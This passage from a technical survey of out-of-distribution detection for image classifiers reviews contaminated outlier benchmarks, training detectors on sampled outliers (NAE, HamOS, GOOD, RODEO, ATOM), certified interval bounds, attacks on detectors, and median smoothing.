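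Bitterwolf and colleagues also report that, among the Species images a strong detector accepted, more than 85 percent contained an ImageNet object, compared with 57 percent of the whole set. Selecting only the accepted images therefore raises the share of inliers, and searching for the lowest scores is a much stronger form of selection.

Species is also the one collection of photographs that was consistently harder than the near outliers in Mukhoti and colleagues' ImageNet experiments. For ViT-B-16 with the entropy score, the AUROC was 0.632 on Species and 0.806 on the near outliers. Contamination could explain much of this. If 57 percent of the Species images are inliers and score like ordinary ones, a detector with an AUROC of 0.81 on the genuine outliers would get

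0.43 × 0.81 + 0.57 × 0.5 = 0.63.

The model is too simple, though, because it implies that even a perfect detector could score no higher than 0.715, and the best one in the paper scored 0.773. The inliers in Species may be harder to recognise than ordinary ones, or Mukhoti and colleagues' selection may contain fewer inliers.

Their own generator could also produce inliers, since it learned from them. As a check, they ran a second ensemble on its CIFAR-10 images, and for most of them the ensemble did not predict the class that the image was derived from. But an image that started as a cat and is classified as a dog may actually show a dog, which would make it an inlier, rather than something outside the ten classes.

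*Out-of-distribution Detection Learning with Unreliable Out-of-distribution Sources* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2023) calls this problem mistaken OOD generation. The paper is about methods that train detectors on generated outliers. These methods usually fit a generator to the inliers and then select outputs that seem unusual, such as those from early in its training. The selected images can still include a recognisable horse when horses are inliers.

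To measure the damage, they trained a classifier on CIFAR-100 and a set of outliers that included real inliers mislabelled as outliers. As the share of inliers in that set rose from 0 to 75 percent, the share of test outliers that the detector accepted rose from 35.70 to 64.21 percent, at a threshold that accepts 95 percent of inliers. The mislabelled images were real photographs, so the experiment shows how harmful wrong labels are in training, but not how often a generator causes them.

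### Checking by people

Bitterwolf and colleagues conclude that a clean and difficult outlier set requires manual checking. They built one for ImageNet-1k, called NINCO, by inspecting every image themselves. It contains 5,879 images in 64 classes.

Human annotators also make mistakes. Rozumnyi and colleagues rechecked 474 images that earlier annotators had placed outside all ImageNet-1k classes. Two annotators judged each image independently, using a reverse image search and a description from a language model that can process images, and a third joined them when they disagreed. The annotators confirmed 43.2 percent of the images as outliers, found an ImageNet object in 41.6 percent, and could not settle the remaining 15.2 percent.

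Generated images are harder to label than photographs. A photograph of a husky shows a real animal, and a reverse image search may lead to a page that names its breed. A generated animal has no breed apart from what it looks like, so a picture halfway between a husky and a wolf may have no correct label.

Checking also takes more work for a search than for a fixed set, because the search produces new images for each new detector. For the GAN model alone, Yoon and colleagues' 14 detectors and two outlier datasets yield 140,000 final images. A tester could check a random sample of them, or only the lowest-scoring ones. If most are inliers, discarding them is not enough, because the chains were moving mostly among inliers and may have missed the real failures.

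### A classifier as gatekeeper

An easier remedy is a second classifier that removes inliers before they are counted, as the disagreement filter of Mukhoti and colleagues is meant to do. Bitterwolf and colleagues object that a filter good enough for difficult outliers would already have to solve the problem being tested. This objection does not fully hold if the filter has learned the outlier classes, which the detector has not. In their experiments, the best detector accepted 98 percent of photographs of Galápagos fur seals, which it tended to confuse with sea lions. A classifier trained on the larger ImageNet-21k, which has a class for fur seals, identified 92 percent of them correctly but still labelled 6 percent as sea lions.

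A search magnifies such errors, so a gatekeeper that is adequate for a fixed set may be inadequate for a search. In the wolf example, suppose that a gatekeeper detects 99 percent of the huskies and that the chain never moves to an image the gatekeeper has rejected. Only one image in 100,000 is then an undetected husky. For the lowest of 2,000 random images, the AUROC rises from 0.43 to 0.99. For the ideal chain it rises only from 0.01 to 0.61, because the chain still favours the few huskies that the gatekeeper missed.

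Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, grade images by their distance from ImageNet-1k instead of making a yes-or-no decision. They compare the question of when an image becomes an outlier to the ancient puzzle of how many grains can be taken from a heap before it stops being one. Their benchmark measures distance with CLIP, a model trained on images with their captions. It splits CLIP's features into content and style parts, and divides the distance for each into eight levels. For most detectors, the AUROC on photographs rose by nearly 40 percentage points from the lowest to the highest level of content difference.

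They also built a generated version with SDXL-Turbo, a diffusion model that makes images from text. The prompts combine ImageNet-21k labels with 51 styles, such as watercolour and stained glass, and each combination of levels has 5,000 images. They used CLIP to grade the prompts rather than the images, so an image that does not match its prompt may have the wrong level.

At the lower levels of content difference, most detectors did better on the generated images than on photographs. Long and colleagues suspect that the detectors partly responded to traces left by the generator. This is the opposite of the husky problem, since a detector can get credit for rejecting an image without detecting that its content is new.

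Other work uses diffusion models to make outliers for training. For example, *Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses a detector score to guide Stable Diffusion as it repaints images.

### Content that cannot overlap

The surest way to avoid wrong labels is to choose outliers from a source that cannot contain inliers. Zheng and colleagues try to do this inside the generator by taking stand-in inliers from one region of the latent space and outliers from another, and training the generator so that distant codes give distant images. This is meant to separate the two groups of generated images, but it does not separate the outliers from real inliers. That separation happens only later, while the detector is being trained, so the method cannot guarantee that a test set's labels are correct.

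Simple drawn images are safer to use as outliers. *ICONIC-444* has 25 types, including plain colours and random shapes, with 500 images of each. Bitterwolf and colleagues use 17 types and count a test as failed if the detector accepts more than 10 percent of the images. They found that a ConvNeXt classifier with a Mahalanobis score accepted every black, white and grey image, which is a serious fault in a system whose camera may fail or be covered.

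Such tests have unambiguous labels, but they show little about how well a detector handles outliers that resemble the inliers. *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) finds that some benchmarks are trivial while others contain outliers that are practically undetectable, and that the choice of outliers affects the results more than the choice of detector. For a detector trained on CIFAR-10, images of house numbers and faces lie between these extremes. They vary in many natural ways, and a person can tell at a glance that they belong to none of the dataset's ten classes.

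## Training a detector on sampled outliers

When a Markov chain finds a house number that the detector accepts, the image is already known to be an outlier, so an engineer could add it to the training data and teach the detector to reject it. But the detector may learn to reject only these images and similar ones, and still accept outliers from a different source.

The normalized autoencoder (NAE), one of the detectors in Evaluation via Generation, is trained on its own mistakes. Yoon, Noh and Park designed it for outlier detection, and its training uses almost the same Markov chain as the later test.

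### Reconstruction error as an energy

Training an ordinary autoencoder lowers its reconstruction error on the training images but does nothing to raise the error elsewhere. The autoencoder may therefore accurately reconstruct outliers that lie between clusters of training data or combine familiar parts, such as a 4 laid over a 7, which looks like a 9. When Yoon, Noh and Park left the digit 1 out of the training data and used it as the outlier, an ordinary autoencoder had an AUROC of 0.131, which means it usually reconstructed a 1 better than a digit it had trained on.

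NAE keeps the autoencoder and its score f(x) = ‖x − r(x)‖², but turns the score into a probability density over images:

p_θ(x) = exp(−f(x)/T) / Ω.

Here θ stands for the network's weights, and Ω is the integral of exp(−f(x)/T) over all possible images. This is a Gibbs distribution like the adversarial distribution, but over images instead of latent codes. Since the density must integrate to 1, training can raise it on the training images only by lowering it elsewhere.

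Training minimises the average of −log p_θ(x) over the training data, which is

loss = E_data[f(x)]/T + log Ω.

The first term is the loss of an ordinary autoencoder, divided by T. The second is new, and nobody can compute Ω for images. But training needs only the gradient of log Ω with respect to the weights:

∇ log Ω = (1/Ω) ∫ ∇ exp(−f(x)/T) dx = −(1/T) ∫ [exp(−f(x)/T)/Ω] ∇f(x) dx.

The expression in square brackets is p_θ(x), so the last integral is the average of ∇f over images drawn from the model itself. The gradient of the loss therefore has two terms:

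∇ loss = (1/T) × (E_data[∇f(x)] − E_model[∇f(x′)]).

A training step moves against this gradient. It lowers the reconstruction error on training images x and raises it on the model's own samples x′, called negative samples.

Suppose only three images exist: a digit, a blank image and a patch of noise. The training data contains only the digit. The reconstruction errors are 1, 1 and 5, and T = 1, so the model gives the digit and the blank image a probability of about 0.50 each and the noise about 0.01. If the network could change each error separately, the gradient for each error would be the image's share of the training data minus its probability under the model, or 0.50 for the digit, −0.50 for the blank image and −0.01 for the noise. Training would therefore push the error on the blank image up as hard as it pushes the error on the digit down. It would barely change the error on the noise,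 which the detector already rejects.

The same formula limits the harm from negative samples that are really inliers. Once the model matches the data, its samples look like training images, so the two terms cancel. A classifier trained on fixed outlier labels lacks this correction.

### A chain in the decoder's latent space

Every training step needs new samples from the model, and the chains can't converge each time in a space of 3,072 dimensions. The result therefore depends on where each chain starts. One established method, contrastive divergence, starts at a training image and takes a few steps, so it never reaches an accepted outlier that lies far from the data. Another, persistent contrastive divergence, continues the chains from the previous training step, but these chains can become so similar that they cover only some of the model's high-density regions.

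Yoon, Noh and Park use the structure of the autoencoder to find a better start. Its second half, the decoder g, turns a latent code z into an image. An image that the autoencoder rebuilds well must lie close to some output of the decoder, so they first run a short Langevin chain over latent codes, with the target

q(z) ∝ exp(−f(g(z))/T_z),

where T_z is the temperature of this chain. The decoder turns the final code into an image, and a second Langevin chain starts from that image and moves through pixel space. Its last state is the negative sample.

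The target q(z) is the adversarial distribution of Evaluation via Generation, with the decoder as the generator. Unlike the test chain, the training chain follows the gradient, and it takes ten steps in the standard setting for digits, compared with 2,000 in the test. More importantly, NAE's decoder is trained on inliers, while the tester's StyleGAN2 is trained on house numbers or faces.

The choice of starting point accounts for nearly all of NAE's advantage. Yoon, Noh and Park held out each of the ten MNIST digits in turn and averaged the AUROCs.

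| Training | Average AUROC on the held-out digit |
|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 0.677 |
| NAE with contrastive divergence | 0.679 |
| NAE with persistent contrastive divergence | 0.682 |
| NAE with a latent chain | 0.955 |

The extra term in the loss has almost no benefit with either of the older samplers. In a shorter experiment on the digit 9, the AUROC was 0.839 without a latent chain, 0.936 with 10 latent steps and 0.952 with 50.

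Training on negative samples also removed some of the ordinary autoencoder's worst failures on CIFAR-10. The AUROC rose from 0.175 to 0.920 on SVHN and from 0.006 to 0.963 on plain grey images. (Evaluation via Generation gives slightly different values for SVHN.) However, NAE first needs to be trained as an ordinary autoencoder. In the experiment on the digit 9, it reached only 0.552 without this pretraining and 0.945 after 50 rounds of it.

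A successor shortens the distance that the chain has to travel. Yoon, Noh and colleagues (2023), in *Energy-Based Models for Anomaly Detection*, call their method manifold projection-diffusion recovery. It uses a separate autoencoder that has already learned from the inliers and no longer changes. Its encoder e compresses a training image x into a code, and Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ turns this into a noisy code z̃. The detector then learns to make the original image probable given the noisy code:

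p(x | z̃) ∝ exp(−f(x) − ‖z̃ − e(x)‖²/(2σ²)).

The gradient has the same two terms as before, but the negative samples now come from this distribution, which favours images that the detector accepts and whose codes lie near z̃. In practice, the second part of the exponent has a weight of only 0.0001, because another term in the loss keeps the scores small. A short chain starts at z̃ and moves through the latent space, then a second chain continues in pixel space. Adding noise to the code changes colours and shapes, whereas pixel noise would only make the picture grainy.

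With CIFAR-10 as the inliers, the version that scores images by reconstruction error did better than NAE on four of five outlier sets. Its AUROC on SVHN was 0.981, compared with 0.935 for NAE, but on CelebA it was 0.828, compared with 0.874. For these results, the negative samples came from three fixed autoencoders, with 32, 64 and 128 latent coordinates. When only one of them supplied the samples, the AUROC on SVHN was 0.827, 0.933 and 0.989 respectively. How well the detector recognised SVHN's house numbers therefore depended largely on the choice of autoencoder, even though none of the three had been trained on house numbers.

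### Outliers that the detector already rejects

Both of these methods sample images with low scores, which the current detector classifies as inliers. Several newer methods start near the inliers and move towards higher scores. The detector already classifies the resulting samples as outliers, and training on them sharpens its existing boundary.

*Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li and Zhang, 2025) introduces HamOS, a method that does this with features instead of images. An extra output of the classifier maps each image to a point on a sphere of radius 1, where images of the same class should form a cluster. HamOS then generates outliers as follows.

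1. Choose a class u and one of the classes closest to it, v. Start a chain halfway between the centres of the two clusters.
2. Measure the outlyingness of a point z as P(z) = ½(d_u(z) + d_v(z)), where d_u(z) is the distance from z to its k-th nearest training point in class u, and d_v(z) is the same for class v.
3. Run Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on the sphere with the energy −log P(z), so that the target density is proportional to P(z).
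4. Put each proposal through the usual Metropolis test and then through a second test, the barrier. The barrier refuses the point if the estimated density of inliers there is more than e^δ times the density at the starting point, where δ is a constant.
5. Keep the chain's position after each round, whether or not the chain has converged, and repeat with other pairs of classes.
6. Train the network so that the collected points do not belong to any class.

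(The loss printed for the last step is the average log-probability over the classes. That average is lowest when one class has nearly all the probability, so its sign is presumably a misprint.)

The sampler is only mildly biased towards outlying points. If a move raises the outlyingness from 0.7 to 1.1, the target density rises only by a factor of 1.1/0.7, or about 1.6. This suits Li and Zhang's aim of drawing samples with many degrees of outlyingness. Starting the chain halfway between two clusters places many samples in the gaps between classes, and the barrier stops the chain from entering a cluster and returning inliers labelled as outliers.

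The table gives the share of outliers accepted at a threshold that accepts 95 percent of inliers, averaged over several fixed outlier datasets. The competing methods also retrain the classifier.

| Inliers | HamOS | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10.5% | 14.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 46.7% | 49.6% |
| ImageNet-1k | 44.6% | 45.6% |

Li and Zhang report the first two gains as 27.17 and 5.96 percent. These are relative reductions, equal to 3.9 and 3.0 percentage points. The gain on CIFAR-100 is about twice the standard deviation across runs, which is 1.4 points for HamOS and 1.8 for its competitor.

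Sampling features takes less computation than generating images, but a person cannot look at a feature vector and judge whether it represents an outlier, and there may be no image that produces it. At test time, the detector scores an image by its distance from the training features, so it accepts a house number when the network places that image close to them. The barrier prevents HamOS from sampling in this region, so HamOS cannot sample the features of the detector's worst failures. It may still correct some of them indirectly, if training makes the clusters more compact and moves the house numbers away from them.

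Outliers created as images are easier to inspect than outliers created as features. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (Du, 2025) covers an earlier method of each kind, and the one that creates images uses a diffusion model. *GOOD* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) steers the diffusion model more directly. It is unrelated to the 2020 certified detector of the same name.

A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it step by step until an image remains. GOOD (2025) gives Stable Diffusion a description of an inlier class, such as a hen, and at each step nudges the image in the direction that raises a detector score. One set of images uses the classifier's free energy,

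E(x) = −log Σ_k exp(s_k(x)),

where s_k(x) is the classifier's raw output for class k before conversion into a probability. The other set uses the distance to the k-th nearest training feature. Small nudges leave a nearly ordinary hen, while large ones change the style and the content. Gao and colleagues combine 25 settings of the step size to get outliers of varying difficulty, and then train the classifier to separate about 23,000 generated images from the inliers. In their examples, the changes often affect the comb, feathers or claws of a hen. Whether a hen with a distorted comb has stopped being a hen is the labelling problem again.

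On ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, GOOD (2025) accepted 17.7 percent of the outliers at the same kind of threshold, compared with 33.9 percent for the next best method. Much of this improvement came from a new score that combines free energy with distance in feature space. The original classifier accepted 48.7 percent, and training on the generated images reduced this to 30.8 percent with free energy as the score. The fair comparison for the generated images is therefore 30.8 percent against 33.9 percent.

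The combined score also needs information that a deployed detector does not have. Gao and colleagues set the weight of each part by comparing the feature distances of the whole test set with those of held-out inliers, but a filter in front of a classifier has to judge each image as it arrives. The same image could also get different scores in different test sets, so a tester would have to fix the weight to give f(g(z)) a definite value before searching it with a Markov chain.

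### Outliers for adversarial training

Adversarial training is the standard way to make a classifier resist small changes to its input. At each step, the program looks for the most damaging change within a fixed distance of each training image, and the classifier learns from the altered images. Training an outlier detector this way requires outliers, because otherwise the training data would include no examples of how an attacker might disguise one. *RODEO* (Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues, 2025) generates these outliers from the inliers.

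Their method first looks for words close in meaning to the name of an inlier class. For "screw" it might choose "nail", and it also adds descriptions of defects, such as "broken screw". It then adds noise to a photograph of a screw and uses a diffusion model to remove it, while CLIP steers the image towards the new description. The amount of noise varies, so some results stay closer to the original photograph than others. A filter discards images that still match the word "screw" too well. Finally, the method adversarially trains a classifier with the generated images as an additional class, and uses the classifier's output for that class as the detector score.

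Mirzaei and colleagues use a simple model to explain why the training outliers should lie near the inliers. Suppose the inliers are numbers scattered around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the test outliers are scattered around 4 with the same standard deviation, and an attacker can move any number by 0.5. If the training outliers also lie around 4, the best boundary is at 2, and the attacker can get 7 percent of the test outliers accepted as inliers. If the training outliers lie around 8, the best boundary is at 4, and the attacker can get 69 percent accepted.

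In the main experiment, one class of a dataset served as the inliers and the others as the outliers. An attack of 1,000 steps altered the images to raise the scores of inliers and lower those of outliers. It could change each pixel value by up to 8/255 in small images and 2/255 in large ones. Averaged over 11 datasets, RODEO had an AUROC of 0.837 without the attack and 0.635 under it. The next best detector under attack reached 0.317. The detector that did best without the attack fell from 0.901 to 0.037 under it.

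The average includes some failures. RODEO's AUROC under attack was only 0.149 on photographs of industrial products with defects, and 0.338 on SVHN with one digit as the inlier class and the other digits as outliers.

A second experiment kept the adversarial training and changed only the source of the outliers. On six datasets, the average AUROC under attack was 0.071 with random noise, 0.365 with ImageNet photographs and 0.656 with RODEO's generated images. On CIFAR-10, ImageNet photographs did almost as well as the generated images (0.693 against 0.702). The generated images helped much more on data unlike ImageNet, such as head scans, where the AUROC rose from 0.013 to 0.686. Generated outliers are therefore most useful when no suitable collection of real outliers exists.

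### From better scores to robustness

These methods favour different outliers, but none of their main experiments includes a search through a generator.

| Method | What it samples | Which outliers it favours | Main tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAE | images, starting from its own decoder | those the detector accepts | fixed sets |
| Manifold projection-diffusion recovery | images, starting near a training image | those the detector accepts | fixed sets |
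| HamOS | feature vectors | those with higher scores | fixed sets |
| GOOD (2025) | images from a diffusion model | those with higher scores | fixed sets |
| RODEO | images from a diffusion model | those that match a chosen description | fixed sets and norm-ball attacks |

Only NAE was later tested with such a search, in Evaluation via Generation, where its AUROC on house numbers fell almost to 0. Selecting the lowest-scoring images could explain much of that fall, but the result is no evidence that training NAE on its own low-score samples had protected it against a different generator.

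One reason may be that NAE's training loss hardly notices small regions of accepted outliers. Suppose that the model matches the data perfectly, except that it places a share q of its probability in a region that contains only outliers. Its density on every inlier is then 1 − q times the correct value, which raises the loss by

−log(1 − q) ≈ q.

If q is one in a million, the loss is only 0.000001 above its minimum, and even a perfect sampler would draw just one in a million negative samples from the region. The density there can still be high, because the region may have a tiny volume. A region that is 0.5 percent narrower than another in each of 3,072 directions has about one five-millionth of its volume. If the inliers filled the larger region evenly and the outliers filled the smaller one evenly, the model would give the outliers about five times the density of the inliers, and therefore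 lower scores. A detector can thus have an almost perfect training loss and still give its lowest scores to outliers, and a search for the minimum score would lead to those outliers.

NAE's real sampler is far from perfect, which makes such regions harder to remove. Its chain starts from images produced by a decoder trained only on animals and vehicles, and it may never come near a sharp picture of a house number, which is where the tester's generator starts.

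Mirzaei and colleagues also show the same problem geometrically. Suppose the inliers lie very close to one point and the outliers lie at a fixed distance from it, in any direction. If all the training outliers lie in one direction, the best boundary is a flat surface halfway between them and the inliers. The detector then scores outliers on the opposite side as even more normal than the inliers. It catches an outlier only if its direction is within 60 degrees of the training outliers' direction, which in 64 dimensions is true of about one direction in 90,000. Training outliers spread over all directions would give a spherical boundary that catches every outlier at that distance, but no practical sample covers all directions in so many dimensions.

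RODEO's norm-ball results show that it is harder for an attacker to disguise the test outliers with small pixel changes, but they do not show what happens when the outlier itself changes. ATOM's results showed that a detector can resist the first kind of change without resisting the second.

To find out whether training on sampled outliers repairs a detector, an experimenter would need at least two generators. The experimenter would train the detector on accepted outliers from one generator, such as one that produces house numbers, and then test it with new searches through that generator and another, such as one that produces faces. Training a copy of the detector on random images from the first generator would show whether outliers found by the search improve the detector more than random images do. If the scores improved only for house numbers, the detector would have learned about one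 source of outliers, or about the traces that its generator leaves in an image.

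## Detectors hardened or certified against small perturbations

Mirzaei and colleagues measured RODEO's robustness by attacking it, so a stronger attack might still reveal worse failures. Some detectors come with a proof that no attack of a given size can push the score below a certain level. For an outlier x and a radius ε, this robustness guarantee is a number b such that

f(x′) ≥ b for all x′ with max_i |x′_i − x_i| ≤ ε.

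If b exceeds the threshold η, the detector rejects every image in the ball around x.

The score of any image that an attack finds in the ball is an upper bound on the lowest score there, and a proof gives the lower bound b. Replacing each outlier's score with its b gives the guaranteed AUROC. The true worst-case AUROC lies between this value and the AUROC under attack.

### Interval bounds

In *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) present GOOD, a method that computes such a bound by propagating intervals through a classifier. Its score is the negative of the classifier's confidence (its highest class probability), so a lower bound on the score gives an upper bound on the confidence.

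The calculation starts with the range of possible values for each pixel and works out, layer by layer, the smallest and largest value each neuron could take. Suppose that an image has only two pixels, with values x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.3, that ε = 0.1, and that the network has two neurons and two classes.

1. In the ball, x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and x₂ between 0.2 and 0.4.
2. The first neuron computes h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂). Its smallest value is 2 × 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.4 and its largest is 2 × 0.6 − 0.2 = 1.0.
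3. The second neuron computes h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂), which lies between 0.6 and 1.0.
4. The raw outputs for the two classes are h₁ and h₂. Their difference h₁ − h₂ lies between 0.4 − 1.0 = −0.6 and 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4.
5. With two classes, the confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−|h₁ − h₂|)). Since the difference is at most 0.6 in size, the confidence is at most 0.65 anywhere in the ball.

The unaltered image has a confidence of 0.52. Both neurons stay positive throughout the ball, so the difference is x₁ − 2x₂, which lies between −0.4 and 0.2, and the best possible attack reaches a confidence of 0.60. The bound of 0.65 is correct but loose because it comes from a difference of −0.6, which is impossible, since the same image would need x₁ = 0.4 in the first neuron and x₁ = 0.6 in the second.

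With more classes, let B_kl be the upper bound on the difference between the raw outputs of classes k and l. Then

confidence ≤ max over k of 1 / Σ_l exp(−B_kl).

If there are ten classes and no output can exceed another by more than 1, for example, the confidence is at most 23 percent.

In a deep network, the slack grows from layer to layer. On CIFAR-10, every detector that Bitterwolf and colleagues trained without interval bounds had a guaranteed AUROC of 0, so the researchers train the network to keep the bounds small around outliers. Each training outlier adds log(B²/2 + 1) to the loss, where B is the largest of its B_kl. The logarithm is needed because B can start out several orders of magnitude larger than the ordinary loss.

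The training outliers are 50 million images from 80 Million Tiny Images. Some show animals or vehicles from the CIFAR-10 classes, and forcing confidence down around those images also lowers it on the inliers. For CIFAR-10, Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore prefer GOOD-80, which applies the bound only to the 80 percent of outliers in each batch with the smallest loss. For the remaining outliers, training lowers confidence only on the images themselves, not throughout the ball around them. For one picture of a chimpanzee, GOOD-80 guarantees that confidence in every class stays below 22.7 percent when each value changes by at most 0.01, compared with 10 percent for complete uncertainty.

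The table compares some of their detectors. GOOD-100 applies the bound to every training outlier. ACET trains on attacked outliers without a proof.

| Inliers | Outliers | ε | Detector | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, attacked | AUROC, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | Outlier Exposure | 1.000 | 0.625 | 0 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | ACET | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | GOOD-100 | 0.997 | 0.984 | 0.981 |
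| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | Outlier Exposure | 0.924 | 0.110 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | ACET | 0.907 | 0.745 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | GOOD-80 | 0.856 | 0.482 | 0.423 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | GOOD-100 | 0.700 | 0.547 | 0.542 |

GOOD-80's guaranteed AUROC is nearly perfect with house numbers as the inliers but below chance with CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 guarantee is still high enough to prove that GOOD-80 does better in the worst case than Outlier Exposure. ACET may well be more robust than GOOD-80 on CIFAR-10. Its guaranteed AUROC is 0, but interval bounds are too loose to be informative for a network that wasn't trained to keep them tight, so its true worst case could be anywhere between 0 and 0.745.

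With CIFAR-10 as the inliers and SVHN as the outliers, Bitterwolf and colleagues ran a 500-step gradient attack from five starting points, which lowered the AUROC of their copy of Outlier Exposure to 0.037. The weaker norm-ball attack in Evaluation via Generation, with the same radius, had left Outlier Exposure at 0.566.

Guarantees for outliers reduce accuracy only slightly. GOOD-80 classifies 90.1 percent of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 71.2 percent for a classifier that earlier researchers trained with interval bounds of radius 2/255 around the inliers. The outlier guarantee is less demanding because it only requires the network's outputs to stay close together, whereas a guarantee around an inlier requires the prediction to stay on the correct side of a boundary between similar classes.

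The strength of the guarantee depends on the type of outlier. For a GOOD-100 detector trained on MNIST digits with ε = 0.3, the guaranteed AUROC was 0.994 on greyscale CIFAR-10 images, 0.780 on pictures of clothing and 0.033 on handwritten letters. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) introduced a successor, ProoD, which is designed to give such guarantees with no loss in accuracy or in ordinary outlier detection. ProoD also ensures that the classifier becomes less confident on inputs far from the training data, which GOOD (2020) doesn't.

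### Attacked outliers without a proof

*ATOM* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) uses an attack during training instead of a proof. As in RODEO, the detector score is the classifier's probability for an extra class of outliers. The attack takes five gradient steps on the training outliers and may change each value by up to 8/255, or about 0.031. Half of the outliers in each batch stay unaltered so that the detector also learns to recognise ordinary ones.

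ATOM also selects difficult outliers. Before each pass through the data, it scores 400,000 random images from 80 Million Tiny Images, with lower scores indicating harder outliers. For CIFAR-10, it skips the 50,000 lowest-scoring images, because many of them may be inliers, such as unlabelled dogs and trucks, and trains on the next 100,000. When the inliers are house numbers, which hardly overlap with the auxiliary collection, skipping no images works best.

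Both parts of ATOM, selecting difficult outliers and attacking them during training, contribute to its robustness. On CIFAR-10, at a threshold that rejects 5 percent of inliers, small pixel changes got 99.9 percent of outliers past Outlier Exposure. The figure was still 99.9 percent with selection alone, but fell to 44.3 percent with attacks on random outliers and 20.6 percent with both selection and attacks.

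Chen and colleagues prove a theorem for a simplified problem in which the inliers follow a Gaussian distribution and the detector accepts everything within some distance of a centre. The theorem gives no lower limit for the trained network's score on any actual image.

### Stronger attacks

ATOM's robustness turned out to depend on which inputs were attacked. In *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022), Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues attacked inliers as well as outliers. An attacker could, for example, disable a traffic-sign reader by slightly altering real signs so that the detector rejects them. ATOM never trains on altered inliers, and GOOD (2020) has no guarantee for them.

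A detector has more difficulty withstanding an attack that alters both inliers and outliers than one that alters only one of them. Suppose that an inlier scores 0, an outlier scores 4, and an attack can shift either score by 2.5. Altering only the inlier raises its score to 2.5, which is still below 4, and altering only the outlier lowers its score to 1.5, which is still above 0. Altering both leaves the outlier at 1.5, below the inlier at 2.5, so the detector ranks them in the wrong order.

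The table shows AUROCs for CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255. ALOE trains on perturbed inliers and outliers. HAT is an adversarially trained classifier, used here with OpenMax, a score based on recalibrated classifier outputs. This combination was the best of the earlier defences when both inliers and outliers were attacked.

| Detector | No attack | Inliers altered | Outliers altered | Both altered |
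|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, Mahalanobis distance | 0.995 | 0.136 | 0.495 | 0.000 |
| ATOM | 0.983 | 0.156 | 0.447 | 0.067 |
| ALOE, classifier confidence | 0.843 | 0.664 | 0.538 | 0.287 |
| HAT with OpenMax | 0.821 | 0.613 | 0.648 | 0.415 |
| ATD | 0.943 | 0.837 | 0.862 | 0.693 |

ATOM's AUROC was 0.447 when only the outliers were altered. Chen and colleagues had measured 0.889 with their own attack on a partly different set of outliers. Azizmalayeri and colleagues used 100 attack steps for ATOM and ATD but 10 for the other detectors, so a longer attack might further lower the scores in the other three rows.

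ATD (Adversarially Trained Discriminator) starts with the features of a HAT classifier, which small pixel changes affect less than ordinary features. A GAN's generator learns to produce artificial features, and the discriminator learns to distinguish the features of inliers from these and from the features of real outliers, which are photographs of food. During training, the attack alters the real inliers and outliers but not the generated features. Replacing HAT's features with ordinary ones lowers the AUROC from 0.693 to 0.029 when both inliers and outliers are attacked. Much of ATD's robustness therefore comes from the HAT classifier.

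Azizmalayeri and colleagues also show that a robustness test must attack the detector itself. OSAD, an earlier defence, had seemed robust because its designers attacked only the classifier. Its detection AUROC was 0.813 under that kind of attack but fell to 0.544 when the detector was attacked.

In their 2024 study of 16 post-hoc detectors, Lorenz and colleagues attacked only the classifier. They altered inliers until the classifier gave a wrong answer, then measured whether the detector could tell the altered images from the originals. On ImageNet-1k, with changes of up to 4/255, GEN, which scores images by a kind of entropy of the class probabilities, had an AUROC of 0.002. The attack makes the classifier confident in the wrong class, so a confidence-based score makes the altered image look more normal than the original. Only two detectors, both of which use the Mahalanobis distance, partly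 succeeded. These failures matter for anyone who hopes to catch attacks on a classifier with an outlier detector. But an altered picture of a dog is still an inlier, so the study doesn't measure how easily an attacker can disguise a real outlier.

### The median over noisy copies

Most of the defences above require retraining the network. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) instead adds a step to an existing detector. The method, ROSS, makes 25 copies of the input, adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each, and scores them all with the original detector. It then computes the median m of the 25 scores and their spread s, which is their median distance from m.

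A median ignores a few extreme values, but that alone doesn't stop an attacker, whose change shifts all 25 copies together. The protection comes from the overlap between the noisy copies of the original and those of the altered image. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, and let ‖δ‖ be the Euclidean length of the attacker's change, which is the square root of the sum of its squared values. The new median then lies between two percentiles of the old noisy scores:

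from percentile 100 × Φ(−‖δ‖/σ) to percentile 100 × Φ(‖δ‖/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For a change half as long as the noise width, these are the 31st and 69th percentiles.

Gaussian noise around the original lands on images that score above the old 69th percentile 31 percent of the time. The attacker gains most if these are exactly the images beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to the change. That boundary is 0.5σ from the original, because 31 percent of a Gaussian lies more than 0.5σ from its centre in a given direction. A change of length 0.5σ moves the centre to the boundary, and half of the noise then lands beyond it. At most half of the new scores can therefore exceed the old 69th percentile, so the new median can't exceed it. The argument works for any score, however irregular the network.

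*Position* (2025) gives the corresponding result for classifiers. If the most probable class wins at least a share p₁ of the noisy copies and the runner-up at most p₂, the answer stays the same for every change shorter than

r = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

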